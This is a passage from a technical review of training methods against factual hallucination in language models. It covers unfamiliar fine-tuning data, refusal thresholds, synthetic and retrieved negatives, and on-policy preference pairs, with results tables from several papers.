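The mechanism is less settled. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answer words become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If so, the model would start giving "Lens" as the birthplace of other people. *PRISM* (2026) cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which training on poorly stored facts suppressed the cues that link an answer to its subject, so the model gives a generic, plausible answer even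 when it has stored the right one. The two accounts are compatible, and either would explain why the harm extends to facts the model knew.

### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) predicted more specifically that a fine-tuned model would fall back on a "blind guess" for any unfamiliar question. A blind guess is the mix of answers that such questions usually receive. A model can lower its loss by predicting this mix even when it has no association between a question and its answer.

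They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. For a second model, the right answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over all four letters, and its predictions approached an even split among all four.

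They then compared three ways of labelling TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions:

- With right answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly gave that reply instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it refused about equally often whether the question was familiar or not.

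The last two models were trained on the same number of refusals, so only the placement of those refusals can explain the difference. This is good evidence that positives have to match the particular model. "Lens" is a good positive only for a model that has stored the fact.

### Positives written with retrieved documents

A natural way to get accurate positives is to let a model consult documents while it writes them. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B on biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. They scored the results with FActScore, which breaks a text into single claims and calculates the percentage that a reference source supports.

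| Training | Positive | Negative | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved documents | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised | Own text | – | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised | Retrieval-based text | – | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Own text, high score | Own text, low score | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-based text | Own text | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

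The retrieval-based biographies were far more accurate than the model's own, yet training on them produced a less accurate model. The worst result came from using the retrieval-based biographies as positives and the model's own as negatives. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the retrieved documents that the model did not know.

That explanation fits the work on short answers, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes. The gap between the two supervised models is only 2.2 points. The DPO gap is much larger, but in the design that did worse, one source wrote every positive and another wrote every negative, so the model could have learned any consistent difference between them, such as how much specific detail they give. The model trained this way made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 37 after supervised training on retrieval-based text, and the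 whole increase was in false claims. A model that had learned to make up details it didn't know would produce this pattern, whether the cause was unknown facts, a difference in style or both. Pairs drawn entirely from the model's own text avoid both problems.

Training on human answers had a similar effect on the larger Llama 2 70B. With a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model scored 53.1 on biographies. After supervised training on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, it scored 44.7. Lin and colleagues then used the model's own answers for instructions that call for facts and kept the human answers for the rest, which raised the score to 49.5. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9, so the model improved mainly by leaving out errors. The score on FAVA, another of their test sets, did not improve (54.4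 before, 54.2 after).

Nobody checked the model's own answers for truth before using them in this supervised stage, and many of their claims must have been false. Training on them did less harm than training on human answers because they differed little from what the model was already producing. Making the model more accurate than it was at the start requires selecting among its answers, for example by ranking several samples for factuality.

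*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) challenges the assumption that positives should be chosen for truth. It compares model-generated training data with verified data, and filtering by the model's internal representations with filtering against reference documents. Models hallucinated least when trained on claims that their internal representations marked as true. This supports matching positives to the model, but using only this filter is risky because a popular myth that the model has absorbed would pass it. Checking for both truth and familiarity takes more work but keeps such myths out of the positives.

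Leaving out facts that the model lacks does not work when the purpose of training is to add them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes an alternative by Liu and colleagues, who continued the model's pre-training on the relevant facts before fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning data can then include those facts because they are no longer new to the model.

### How much the chosen side decides

A different line of evidence seems to recommend the best positives available, whatever their source. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a fully flexible network, if chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are drawn independently:

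$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies of answer $y$ among the chosen and rejected responses to prompt $x$. If an answer makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 3. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training multiplies the answer's weight by 9 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Only the ratio matters, so an answer that is rare among the chosen responses can still gain a lot if it is even rarer among the rejected ones. An answer that never appears among the chosen responses cannot gain, however bad the rejected ones are, so the chosen responses limit what the model can learn.

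To test this, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs drawn from five responses to each prompt, ranked by a reward model (a network that scores answers for quality). In one series they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, and in the other they kept the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The ranges below show how much scores varied on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, and on TruthfulQA.

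| Prompts | What varied | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (41,633) | Chosen response | 25.8–36.5 | 56.1–62.2 |
| UltraFeedback (41,633) | Rejected response | 33.6–36.5 | 58.6–62.2 |
| Open Assistant 2 (4,603) | Chosen response | 15.2–20.9 | 47.1–48.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 (4,603) | Rejected response | 19.2–20.9 | 47.4–49.1 |

For conversation, the chosen responses clearly matter more than the rejected ones. For truthfulness, the difference is smaller on UltraFeedback, and on the smaller dataset the rejected responses moved the score slightly more. Still, supervised training on the chosen responses alone produced most of the gain on UltraFeedback, raising TruthfulQA from 46.8 to 57.1. A version of DPO that drew its negatives from the model during training reached 58.0.

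These results justify putting effort into positives, but they measure "quality" by a reward model's score, which reflects neither accuracy nor fit to the model's knowledge. The biographies that Lin and colleagues generated with retrieved documents scored higher on factuality than the model's own, but training on them produced the worst model. When they trained the 70B model on pairs whose positives were selected for helpfulness, false claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while correct ones rose only from 21.1 to 24.6.

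### "I don't know" as a positive

Facts that the model lacks can stay in the data if the positive is a refusal. Gekhman and colleagues took their half-and-half dataset and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and wrong ones from 57.0% to 22.4%, so the model lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered, which was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

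Training on refusals can make a model lose right answers. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) describes a person who writes "I don't know" in the training data because they lack a fact that the model has. Such an example trains the model to withhold information. The randomly placed refusals in the experiment by Kang and colleagues had much the same effect on a larger scale.

A long text such as a biography usually mixes facts that the model knows with others that it does not. The ideal positive would keep only the facts it knows, but Kang and colleagues point out that such texts are expensive to collect. They instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward model to score the factuality of each text. Unfamiliar facts caused a problem for the reward model too. One reward model was trained on text from GPT-3.5, which included true claims unfamiliar to it, so it learned to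 give unfamiliar claims high scores. Another was trained on text from its own base model, where most unfamiliar claims were false, so it learned to give them low scores. On average, 47% of the claims in biographies were true after supervised training, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

### Adaptive Contrastive Learning

*Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines reference answers, the model's own answers and refusals in one method. The method samples several answers to each question and calculates the share that is correct. It then applies two thresholds to this share to sort the questions into known, uncertain and unknown, and uses a different kind of pair for each group.

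This example uses three questions with ten sampled answers each. The lower threshold is 0.7, as in the paper's main results, and the upper threshold is 1.0, which the paper uses as an illustration.

| Question | Correct | Group | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Saudi Arabia | 10 of 10 | Known | Reference answer, "Riyadh" | The model's own "Riyadh" | "I don't know" |
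| Host city of the 1912 Olympics | 8 of 10 | Uncertain | Reference answer, "Stockholm" | "Stockholm" | The model's wrong answer, "London" |
| Birthplace of the goalkeeper | 2 of 10 | Unknown | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | The model's wrong answer, "Lille" |

Each answer enters the loss together with its question, so "I don't know" can be a negative for questions the model reliably answers correctly and a positive for questions it mostly fails to answer correctly. The two correct answers about the goalkeeper go unused, which is reasonable if they were lucky guesses. With an upper threshold of 0.8, the Olympics question would count as known, and both "I don't know" and "London" could be negatives for it.

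The loss again combines next-token training, here on the anchor's answer, with InfoNCE on the hidden states, but the weight of the contrastive term now varies:

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + \max\!\left(\lambda, \frac{L_{\text{gen}}}{L_{\text{ctr}}}\right) L_{\text{ctr}}$$

$L_{\text{gen}}$ is the next-token loss, $L_{\text{ctr}}$ is the InfoNCE loss with a single negative, and $\lambda$ is 1. Training treats the factor in front of $L_{\text{ctr}}$ as a constant. For uncertain and unknown questions, the anchor and positive contain the same words, so the contrastive term does little to pull them together and mainly pushes the wrong answer away.

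The factor also changes how much each negative affects training. For an easy negative, $L_{\text{ctr}}$ and its gradient are both close to zero. Dividing by $L_{\text{ctr}}$ offsets the small gradient, so the formula as printed penalizes an easy negative about as strongly as a difficult one. However, Li and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as an upper bound on the factor, which would require a minimum instead of the maximum, so their code may behave differently from the printed formula.

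They tested the method on two small chat models from 2023. Their main measure, the Truthful rate, is the percentage of all questions that the model either answers correctly or refuses when the sampling had marked them as not known. The baselines were a prompt telling the model to admit ignorance, and supervised training on right answers and refusals. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Model | Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
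|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Prompting | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Supervised | 28.0 | 45.2 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Contrastive | 37.3 | 40.9 | 78.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompting | 50.8 | 5.9 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised | 31.4 | 40.8 | 72.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Contrastive | 24.4 | 49.0 | 73.5 |

Contrastive training recovered the correct answers that LLaMA had lost in supervised training, but did not raise them above the 37.4% the model reached with a prompt and no training, so the whole gain over prompting consists of refusals. Mistral gave fewer correct answers after each stage and ended with less than half as many as when prompted, yet its Truthful rate rose each time. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not used in training, the pattern reversed. Moving from supervised to contrastive training cut LLaMA's correct answers from 32.8% to 21.8% and raised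 Mistral's from 4.8% to 9.3%. The Truthful rate improved for both models, but the method has no consistent effect on how many questions a model answers correctly.

It is also unclear how much of LLaMA's recovery on TriviaQA comes from the contrastive loss. Li and colleagues count every question below the upper threshold as one the model does not know. Read literally, this means the supervised baseline learned to refuse the Olympics question, while the contrastive version learned to answer "Stockholm". This difference in targets could by itself restore some correct answers. Applying the contrastive loss only to uncertain questions gave 36.5% correct answers, compared with 30.0% for unknown questions and 28.7% for known ones. The uncertain group evidently matters most, as the MaybeKnown questions did for Gekhman and colleagues. Using "I don't know" as a negative on known questions, which was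 meant to make the model more confident, achieved little by itself.

### The threshold as a refusal setting

Raising the lower threshold to 0.9 would move the Olympics question into the unknown group and change its positive from "Stockholm" to "I don't know". Li and colleagues trained LLaMA with three values of this threshold and tested it on TriviaQA.

| Lower threshold | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
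|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 34.5 | 77.2 |
| 0.7 | 37.3 | 40.9 | 78.2 |
| 0.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 | 73.6 |

The threshold determines how often the model refuses. Raising it assigns "I don't know" to questions that the model gets right a larger share of the time, and the model then also refuses other questions about which it is equally unsure. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the number of correct answers by almost two thirds. The Truthful rate is nearly the same at 0.5 and 0.7, because it counts a refusal the same as a correct answer.

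The choice of threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Kang and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning experiment with a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average reward for answering is $2p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.6. Models trained with this reward refused unfamiliar questions. When the reward for a refusal was also −3, they guessed. By the same arithmetic, one wrong answer cancels one right answer at a threshold of 0.5, which might suit a pub quiz, and nine right answers at a threshold of 0.9, which might suit a question about drug doses.

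Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model answers a question correctly. If the true rate is 80%, there is still a 12% chance that fewer than seven of the ten samples will be correct, in which case a threshold of 0.7 would give the question "I don't know" as its positive. Drawing more samples reduces this error but takes more computation.

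## Making false answers on purpose: edits, retrieval and instructed errors

A negative example for factual training must be false but plausible enough that the model learns something by rejecting it. These requirements conflict, because a statement that differs only slightly from a true one may also be true.

*FineGen* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with image captions. If a program without access to the photograph tries to make a false caption by changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog", the new caption may describe the picture just as well. It is then a false negative close to the original, which is the most harmful kind. Changing "a red car" to "a furry car" avoids this danger, but a model can reject that caption without using the photograph.

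They solve this by checking every edit against the image. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, replaces one attribute in a true caption and leaves the other words unchanged. It then checks that the new attribute is absent from the image and that the caption makes sense. If the caption fails, the model corrects it using the reason given for the failure and checks it again.

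Making about 100,000 negatives for 10,000 photographs in this way cost Kong and colleagues about $100. Human inspectors found faults in 377 of 11,423 sampled items, or 3.3%. The sample also included true captions and short phrases, so the error rate among the negatives alone could be higher. All three steps apparently used the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which may miss its own mistakes. Kong and colleagues suggest having different models check each other's work.

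Training on these captions improved CLIP, a network that matches images with text, mainly on fine distinctions. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 34.5% on the hardest of four test sets, but only from 75.8% to 76.1% on the easiest. A negative for a factual statement needs the same kind of check, but against a document, a database or a second model's judgement instead of a photograph.

### Imitating the errors of summarizers

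A summary should agree with its article, so it can be checked against the article. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) first examined which errors summarizers make. They had two models, BART and PEGASUS, summarize 150 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, whose summaries reword their articles more freely. Two annotators then marked the errors in the 600 summaries.

The annotators distinguished intrinsic errors, which misstate something in the article, from extrinsic errors, which add something that neither the article nor Wikipedia supports. They put additions confirmed by Wikipedia in a separate category, world knowledge. Extrinsic errors were more common, especially on XSum, where 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one. Annotator agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/Daily Mail (0 is chance and 1 is perfect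 agreement).

The models were usually less confident when they made an extrinsic error. In a summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney, BART wrongly named Manchester City as the opponent and gave the first token of that name a probability of 0.10. It gave "Wayne", which was correct but absent from the article, a probability of 0.92.

Cao and Wang used these observations to design four ways of making negatives. Their example is a summary about a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" and now recovering.

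| Method | Procedure | Result | Condition for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another of the same type from the article | "found emaciated in Bettisfield" | None beyond the matching type |
| Mask and fill | Blank out a name, or two related phrases, and let BART fill the gaps without the article | "found dead in London" | A name or relation absent from both the article and the true summary |
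| Regeneration | Give a summarizer the article and the start of the true summary, and let it write the rest | "found emaciated in Nottinghamshire" | The same |
| Low-confidence output | Let a summarizer write the whole summary | "An injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire" | A low probability for the first token of some name or number |

Swapping takes little compute and needs no trained model, but it only rearranges what is in the article, so it never produces an extrinsic error. It can also produce a true sentence. Bettisfield is a village in what was historically a detached part of Flintshire, so the swapped sentence may well be true of the same owl. Comparing the two names would not reveal this, so it is better to check against the article whether the new sentence could still be true.

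Mask and fill produces extrinsic errors, but BART fills the masks without the article as input, so the result may drift off topic and be easy to reject. Regeneration stays closer to the article, though each negative still begins with human-written text.

Both methods check whether the article contains a name, not whether the statement is true. If BART had filled a gap before "Rooney" with "Wayne", they would have kept the result as a negative. This is defensible if the goal is strict faithfulness to the article, but for factuality it means treating a true statement as false.

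Low-confidence output most closely resembles a summarizer's real errors, but low confidence does not prove an error. Cao and Wang chose the confidence threshold that best matched their annotations, but some correct summaries will still fall below it. These summaries are likely to contain facts that the model has stored but retrieves unreliably, and Gekhman and colleagues found such facts to be the most useful positives.

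### The CLIFF loss and its results

CLIFF gives each article two positives: the reference summary and a version translated into German and back, provided the translation introduces no new names. To represent each summary as a vector, CLIFF averages the outputs from the last layer of the decoder (the part of the network that writes the text) and passes the average through a small additional network. The contrastive loss is InfoNCE, weighted equally with the next-token loss. One of the two positives serves as the anchor, and the article's false summaries are the negatives. The temperature is 1, so a negative with similarity 0.85 to the anchor is pushed away only about twice as strongly as one with similarity 0.1.

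Cao and Wang's main measure was QuestEval, which generates questions from both the article and the summary and scores how well the questions from each can be answered using the other.

| Negatives | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/Daily Mail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Other summaries in the batch | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
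| Entity swap | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| Mask and fill, names | 33.32 | 50.98 | 33.09 | 51.13 |
| Mask and fill, relations | 33.35 | 51.03 | 33.06 | 51.17 |
| Regeneration, names | 33.15 | 51.04 | 33.09 | 50.99 |
| Regeneration, relations | 33.22 | 50.96 | 33.16 | 51.16 |
| Low-confidence output | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Every kind of negative raised the score by less than one point. The differences between methods are too small and inconsistent to rank them. Low-confidence output scored highest or tied for highest in three columns and lowest of the negatives in the fourth. QuestEval is also a rough measure. Its correlation with the share of each summary that annotators marked as wrong was −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/Daily Mail.

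For 100 articles from each dataset, three people compared summaries from the contrastively trained BART models with those from BART trained only on next-token prediction. On XSum, summaries from the model trained on low-confidence negatives were more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. With other summaries from the batch as negatives, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%. On CNN/Daily Mail, both kinds of negative led to summaries that were more factual in about 20% of comparisons and less factual in 2.3%. Realistic negatives, such as the low-confidence ones, therefore seem to help most where the summarizer invents the most. However, they also made the XSum summaries slightly less informative, with raters finding them less informative in 13.0% of comparisons and more informative in 8.7%.

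The same negatives worked less well with unlikelihood training. Cao and Wang applied its penalty to every token of each negative, and the method scored lower than CLIFF on QuestEval in 23 of 28 comparisons. The worst case was BART on XSum with regenerated relations, where the score fell to 30.86, more than two points below training without negatives. Those negatives begin with words from the true summary, so the penalty also discourages correct text. This can't fully explain the drop, because PEGASUS improved slightly with negatives made the same way.

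Combining methods may help because each covers different errors. Adding entity swaps to the low-confidence negatives raised BART's score on CNN/Daily Mail from 51.05 to 51.32. This was the highest score of any combination tested on that dataset, but the gain is again small.

### Retrieved statements and swapped spans

In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) applied a method called MixCL to chatbots that answer from memory, with no article to check against. They used Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which annotators marked the Wikipedia sentence behind each reply. In a pilot study of 200 replies from BART, 24% were false and 27% were irrelevant.

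In MixCL, the marked sentence is the positive, and the negatives come from two sources. The first is a search engine that retrieves Wikipedia sentences sharing distinctive words with the conversation, excluding only those that are among the positives. The second is the model's own output, from which Sun and colleagues removed statements that match the positives, using a natural language inference program.

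The most common problem with retrieved negatives is that they are true. In a conversation about Thierry Henry, the search might return "He was born in Montreal, Quebec, Canada", which is presumably correct about someone else. It might also return a correct answer in different words. Training against whole sentences like these would teach the model more about relevance than truth. An inference program could filter them out by keeping only sentences that contradict the positive once both name the same person.

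MixCL instead combines the two sentences into a false statement. It replaces a span (a run of words) in the positive with a span of the same type from the negative. For example, "He was born and raised in Paris" becomes "He was born and raised in Montreal, Quebec, Canada". It swaps names and dates to imitate false replies, and grammatical units such as noun phrases to imitate irrelevant ones.

Because the program made the swap, it has a record of which tokens are wrong. Let $\tilde z$ be the mixed sentence, and let $\phi_j$ be 1 if token $j$ came from the positive and 0 if it came from the negative. The loss is

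$$L = -\sum_j \bigl[\phi_j \log \pi(\tilde z_j \mid x, \tilde z_{<j}) + (1-\phi_j)\log\bigl(1-\pi(\tilde z_j \mid x, \tilde z_{<j})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Sun and colleagues call this contrastive, but it is next-token training on the true tokens and unlikelihood training on the false ones. They also use ordinary next-token losses on the replies and on Wikipedia text.

The formula has two side effects. First, it does not reward "Paris" at the position of the swap. The penalty on "Montreal" raises the scores of other cities in proportion to their existing probabilities, so if the model gave Lyon a higher probability than Paris, the gap would widen. The mixed sentences reward "Paris" directly only when the random swap falls on a different part of the sentence. Second, the penalty covers the whole span, so it makes "Quebec" less likely after "Montreal", although Montreal is in Quebec.

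Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured knowledge F1, the word overlap between the reply and the marked Wikipedia sentence. They tested on topics both seen and unseen in training.

| Version | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Without model-generated negatives | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Random negatives | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 19.1 | 16.9 |

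On seen topics, random negatives account for 1.7 points of the 3.2-point gain, retrieval adds 0.9 and the model's own output adds another 0.6. Random negatives may do this well because the swap can still turn them into near-copies of the true sentence. For example, a random sentence about a Canadian politician can supply "Montreal", which is then put into the sentence about Henry. On unseen topics, retrieval adds only 0.1 points and the model's own output adds 0.5.

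Knowledge F1 is a poor measure of truth, because a reply that gives Montreal instead of Paris still shares most of its words with the correct sentence. Three experts therefore checked 100 replies for each kind of topic, seen and unseen. On seen topics, 76% of BART's replies and 89% of MixCL's were factual. On unseen topics, the figures were 82% and 87%. The difference on seen topics is fairly convincing, but with 100 replies the difference on unseen topics could easily be chance.

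### Borrowing text about something else

A database allows a stricter check. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains models to describe a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items, such as a house and its number of bedrooms. One of its datasets pairs graphs of houses in Melbourne with advertisements for those houses. The advertisements often contain claims that are not in the graph, so a model trained on them learns to add such claims.

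The negatives for each house were advertisements for other houses. To make sure each advertisement was wrong for the house it was paired with, Hashem and colleagues required the two houses to differ in location, address, property type, and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and parking spaces. For example, an advertisement for a four-bedroom townhouse in Clayton could serve as a negative for a five-bedroom house in Niddrie if the numbers of bathrooms and parking spaces also differed.

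This condition almost eliminates false negatives, and a program can apply it without a model's judgement. But the negatives are easy, because the model can reject the Clayton advertisement on any of six grounds and never needs to detect an error in just one detail. Unsupported claims in the advertisement for the Niddrie house also remain in the positive.

Even so, faithfulness scores improved on FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a text is consistent with its source. Hashem and colleagues also tested telling the model during training how faithful each reference text is, then requesting a highly faithful output.

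| Training | Houses | GenWiki (Wikipedia text) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| Faithfulness labels only | 53.0 | 82.0 |
| Contrastive loss only | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Both | 63.6 | 82.9 |

The gain on houses is surprisingly large for such easy negatives. This may be partly because the loss, like CLIFF's, effectively has a temperature of 1, so easy negatives still affect training.

FactCC is also an uncertain measure. On XSum, Cao and Wang found a correlation of only −0.02 between its scores and the share of a summary that annotators marked as wrong. BARTScore, another automatic measure, also shows a gain from the contrastive loss on houses, but not on GenWiki, where the negatives were random texts chosen without the six-feature condition.

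### Instructing a model to make errors

A capable language model can write false statements on request, which removes the need for parsers and databases. In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) had Llama3-8B-Instruct produce its own training data this way. Each example starts with a passage, a question and the correct answer from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model rewrites the correct answer to make a positive example, then writes three kinds of unfaithful answer.

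One passage says that Arnold Schwarzenegger lobbied the manufacturer AM General to build a civilian Humvee, which it did in 1992. The question asks for the year.

| Instruction | Resulting negative |
|---|---|
| Add outside information | "1992, after Schwarzenegger promised a cameo in Terminator 3" |
| Contradict the passage | "In 1989, AM General finally relented" |
| Leave the question unanswered | A statement that Schwarzenegger owned two of the first civilian Hummers |

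Only the second negative gives a wrong answer to the question. The first contains the correct year and an unsupported detail, and the third is consistent with the passage but does not answer the question. Together they teach a model to stick to the passage and answer the question, which is broader than avoiding falsehoods. Fu describes no separate check on the negatives. A natural check would be to give a second model the passage and ask which part of each negative the passage does not support.

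Training applied InfoNCE to the hidden state of the last token, with the correct answer as the anchor and the three unfaithful answers as negatives. Fu tested the trained model on two sets of questions with passages that deliberately contradict common sense, and scored it by the percentage of answers that followed the passage.

| Method | ECARE_KRE | COSE_KRE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 | 39.9 |
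| Best simple prompt | 69.2 | 51.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 69.8 | 52.9 |
| SI-FACT | 76.0 | 54.2 |

Context-aware decoding leaves the model unchanged and favours words that the passage makes more likely. SI-FACT did better than every alternative, but a simple prompt that directs the model to the passage or presents the passage clearly gave 64% of SI-FACT's improvement on the first set and 83% on the second.

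Because the passages are misleading, a higher score here means the model gives more false answers. Following the passage is desirable when a user's documents are more reliable than the model's memory, but this benchmark tests faithfulness, not factuality. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of the world, was 71.0% before training and 71.4% after. Performance peaked with only 1,000 of the 12,000 available examples. This suggests that the training taught a general habit of following the passage, which takes fewer examples than learning facts.

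Instructed errors can also be too obvious. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) asked three large models to write code completions that each contained one of four errors: an invented method name, an extra argument, an undefined variable or a fictitious import. With the first prompt, the models sometimes wrote names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus". A model trained on those negatives would learn to avoid those words, and such traces of how a negative was made are a common source of shortcuts. Erfanian and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for plausible names. They also found that an early version placed false imports after the code that used them, so they moved each one to the position of the real import.

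### How hard the negatives should be

Erfanian and colleagues also measured how convincing each false completion was. They showed it to three judges, smaller language models that received the surrounding code but no warning that the completion might be wrong. The fool rate is the share of judges who accept it:

$$\text{fool rate} = \frac{\text{number of judges that call the completion correct}}{3}$$

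They trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on three sets of 5,000 examples, matched for programming language and type of error. Given their cut-offs, an easy example fooled none of the judges, a medium one fooled one, and a hard one fooled two or three. They tested on Delulu, a benchmark of code completions that invite these four kinds of error, and measured the percentage of completions identical to the developer's own code.

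| Training examples | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.8 |
| Easy | 32.7 |
| Medium | 37.4 |
| Hard | 37.7 |

Moving from easy to medium examples adds 4.7 points, while moving from medium to hard adds only 0.3. Erfanian and colleagues conclude that medium examples, on which the judges disagree, give the largest gain per example. This is a reasonable guess about negatives in general, but their experiment supports it only weakly.

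All three trained models did worse than the original. Training used only the correct completions, so the negatives just determined which pieces of code went into each set. The result is therefore evidence about which questions are worth training on, but not direct evidence about how hard a rejected response should be. With 16,589 examples per set, the three scores were within a point of each other. In a separate experiment, training on 5,000 examples drawn uniformly from the same pool gave a score of 18.7%, 14 points below even the easy set. A random mixture should have scored much closer to the three sets, so something other than difficulty must have a large effect at this scale.

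A high fool rate is also ambiguous, because a completion that all three judges accept may contain a subtle error or may be correct. Erfanian and colleagues did not run the code to check. They treated the developer's version as right and the altered one as wrong, although a programming task can have several correct solutions. False negatives, meaning correct completions labeled as wrong, are therefore probably most common among the hardest examples. Anyone using a fool rate to select negatives should check the hardest examples first, against a reference or by running the code.

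The same study includes a direct test of whether the negatives help. Using about 100,000 pairs not selected by fool rate, next-token training on the correct completions alone reached 61.7% exact matches. ORPO, which adds a preference term to next-token training and needs no reference model, reached 62.4% with both sides of the pairs, so the false completions added at most 0.7 points. DPO on the same pairs reached only 24.2%, far below the model's score before training. Erfanian and colleagues say DPO makes completions run too long, but cutting them to the correct number of lines raised the score only to 25.8%. Likelihood displacement could explain the rest of the drop, but they did not report the probabilities needed to check this.

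Negatives can also be ordered by difficulty during training. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) uses DPO on synthetic negatives to train detectors, models that judge whether an answer contains a hallucination. It compares random selection of negatives with a curriculum of increasingly difficult ones, using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the curriculum raised F1 from 0.528 to 0.664 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, and from 0.446 to 0.611 on HaluEval, a general one. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.759 and 0.753 with the curriculum, also well above random selection.

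These gains are much larger than those from changing the negatives in CLIFF or MixCL, but they may not come from the order of the negatives. The curriculum also used hard, vetted negatives, while the baseline drew its negatives at random. Training on the curriculum's negatives in shuffled order would separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether the gains would carry over to a model that writes answers, because that model has to produce "Paris" and not just recognize, as a detector does, that "Montreal" is wrong when it appears in the text.

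## Building pairs from the model's own answers

The model being trained makes false statements, so the negatives can come from its own answers, and often the positives can too. Text sampled from that model is called on-policy, and text from people or other models is called off-policy. Pan and colleagues also count text from a recent saved copy of the model as on-policy. This broader definition fits the common practice of generating one batch of answers before training starts.

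For long answers, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to one prompt, such as "Write a short biography of Thierry Henry", with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Split each answer into single claims, such as "Henry was born in Paris".
3. Check each claim.
4. Rank the answers by precision, the share of their claims that pass the check.
5. Select two answers and use the more precise one as the chosen response.

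The errors come from the model's own answers, so nobody has to invent them or guess which ones the model makes. The third step, checking the claims, takes the most time. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography, so the methods below all use programs instead.

### Why real errors may teach more

Lowering the probability of a wrong answer helps little if the model was already unlikely to give it. Suppose that after "Thierry Henry was born in" the model gives Montreal a probability of 0.6, Paris 0.3 and Toronto 0.001. If training lowers the raw score of Montreal by 2 and changes no other score, the probability of Paris rises to 0.62. The same change to Toronto's score leaves Paris at 0.30. An invented negative about Toronto could still help if the network generalized from it to Montreal, but a negative sampled from the model does not depend on such generalization.

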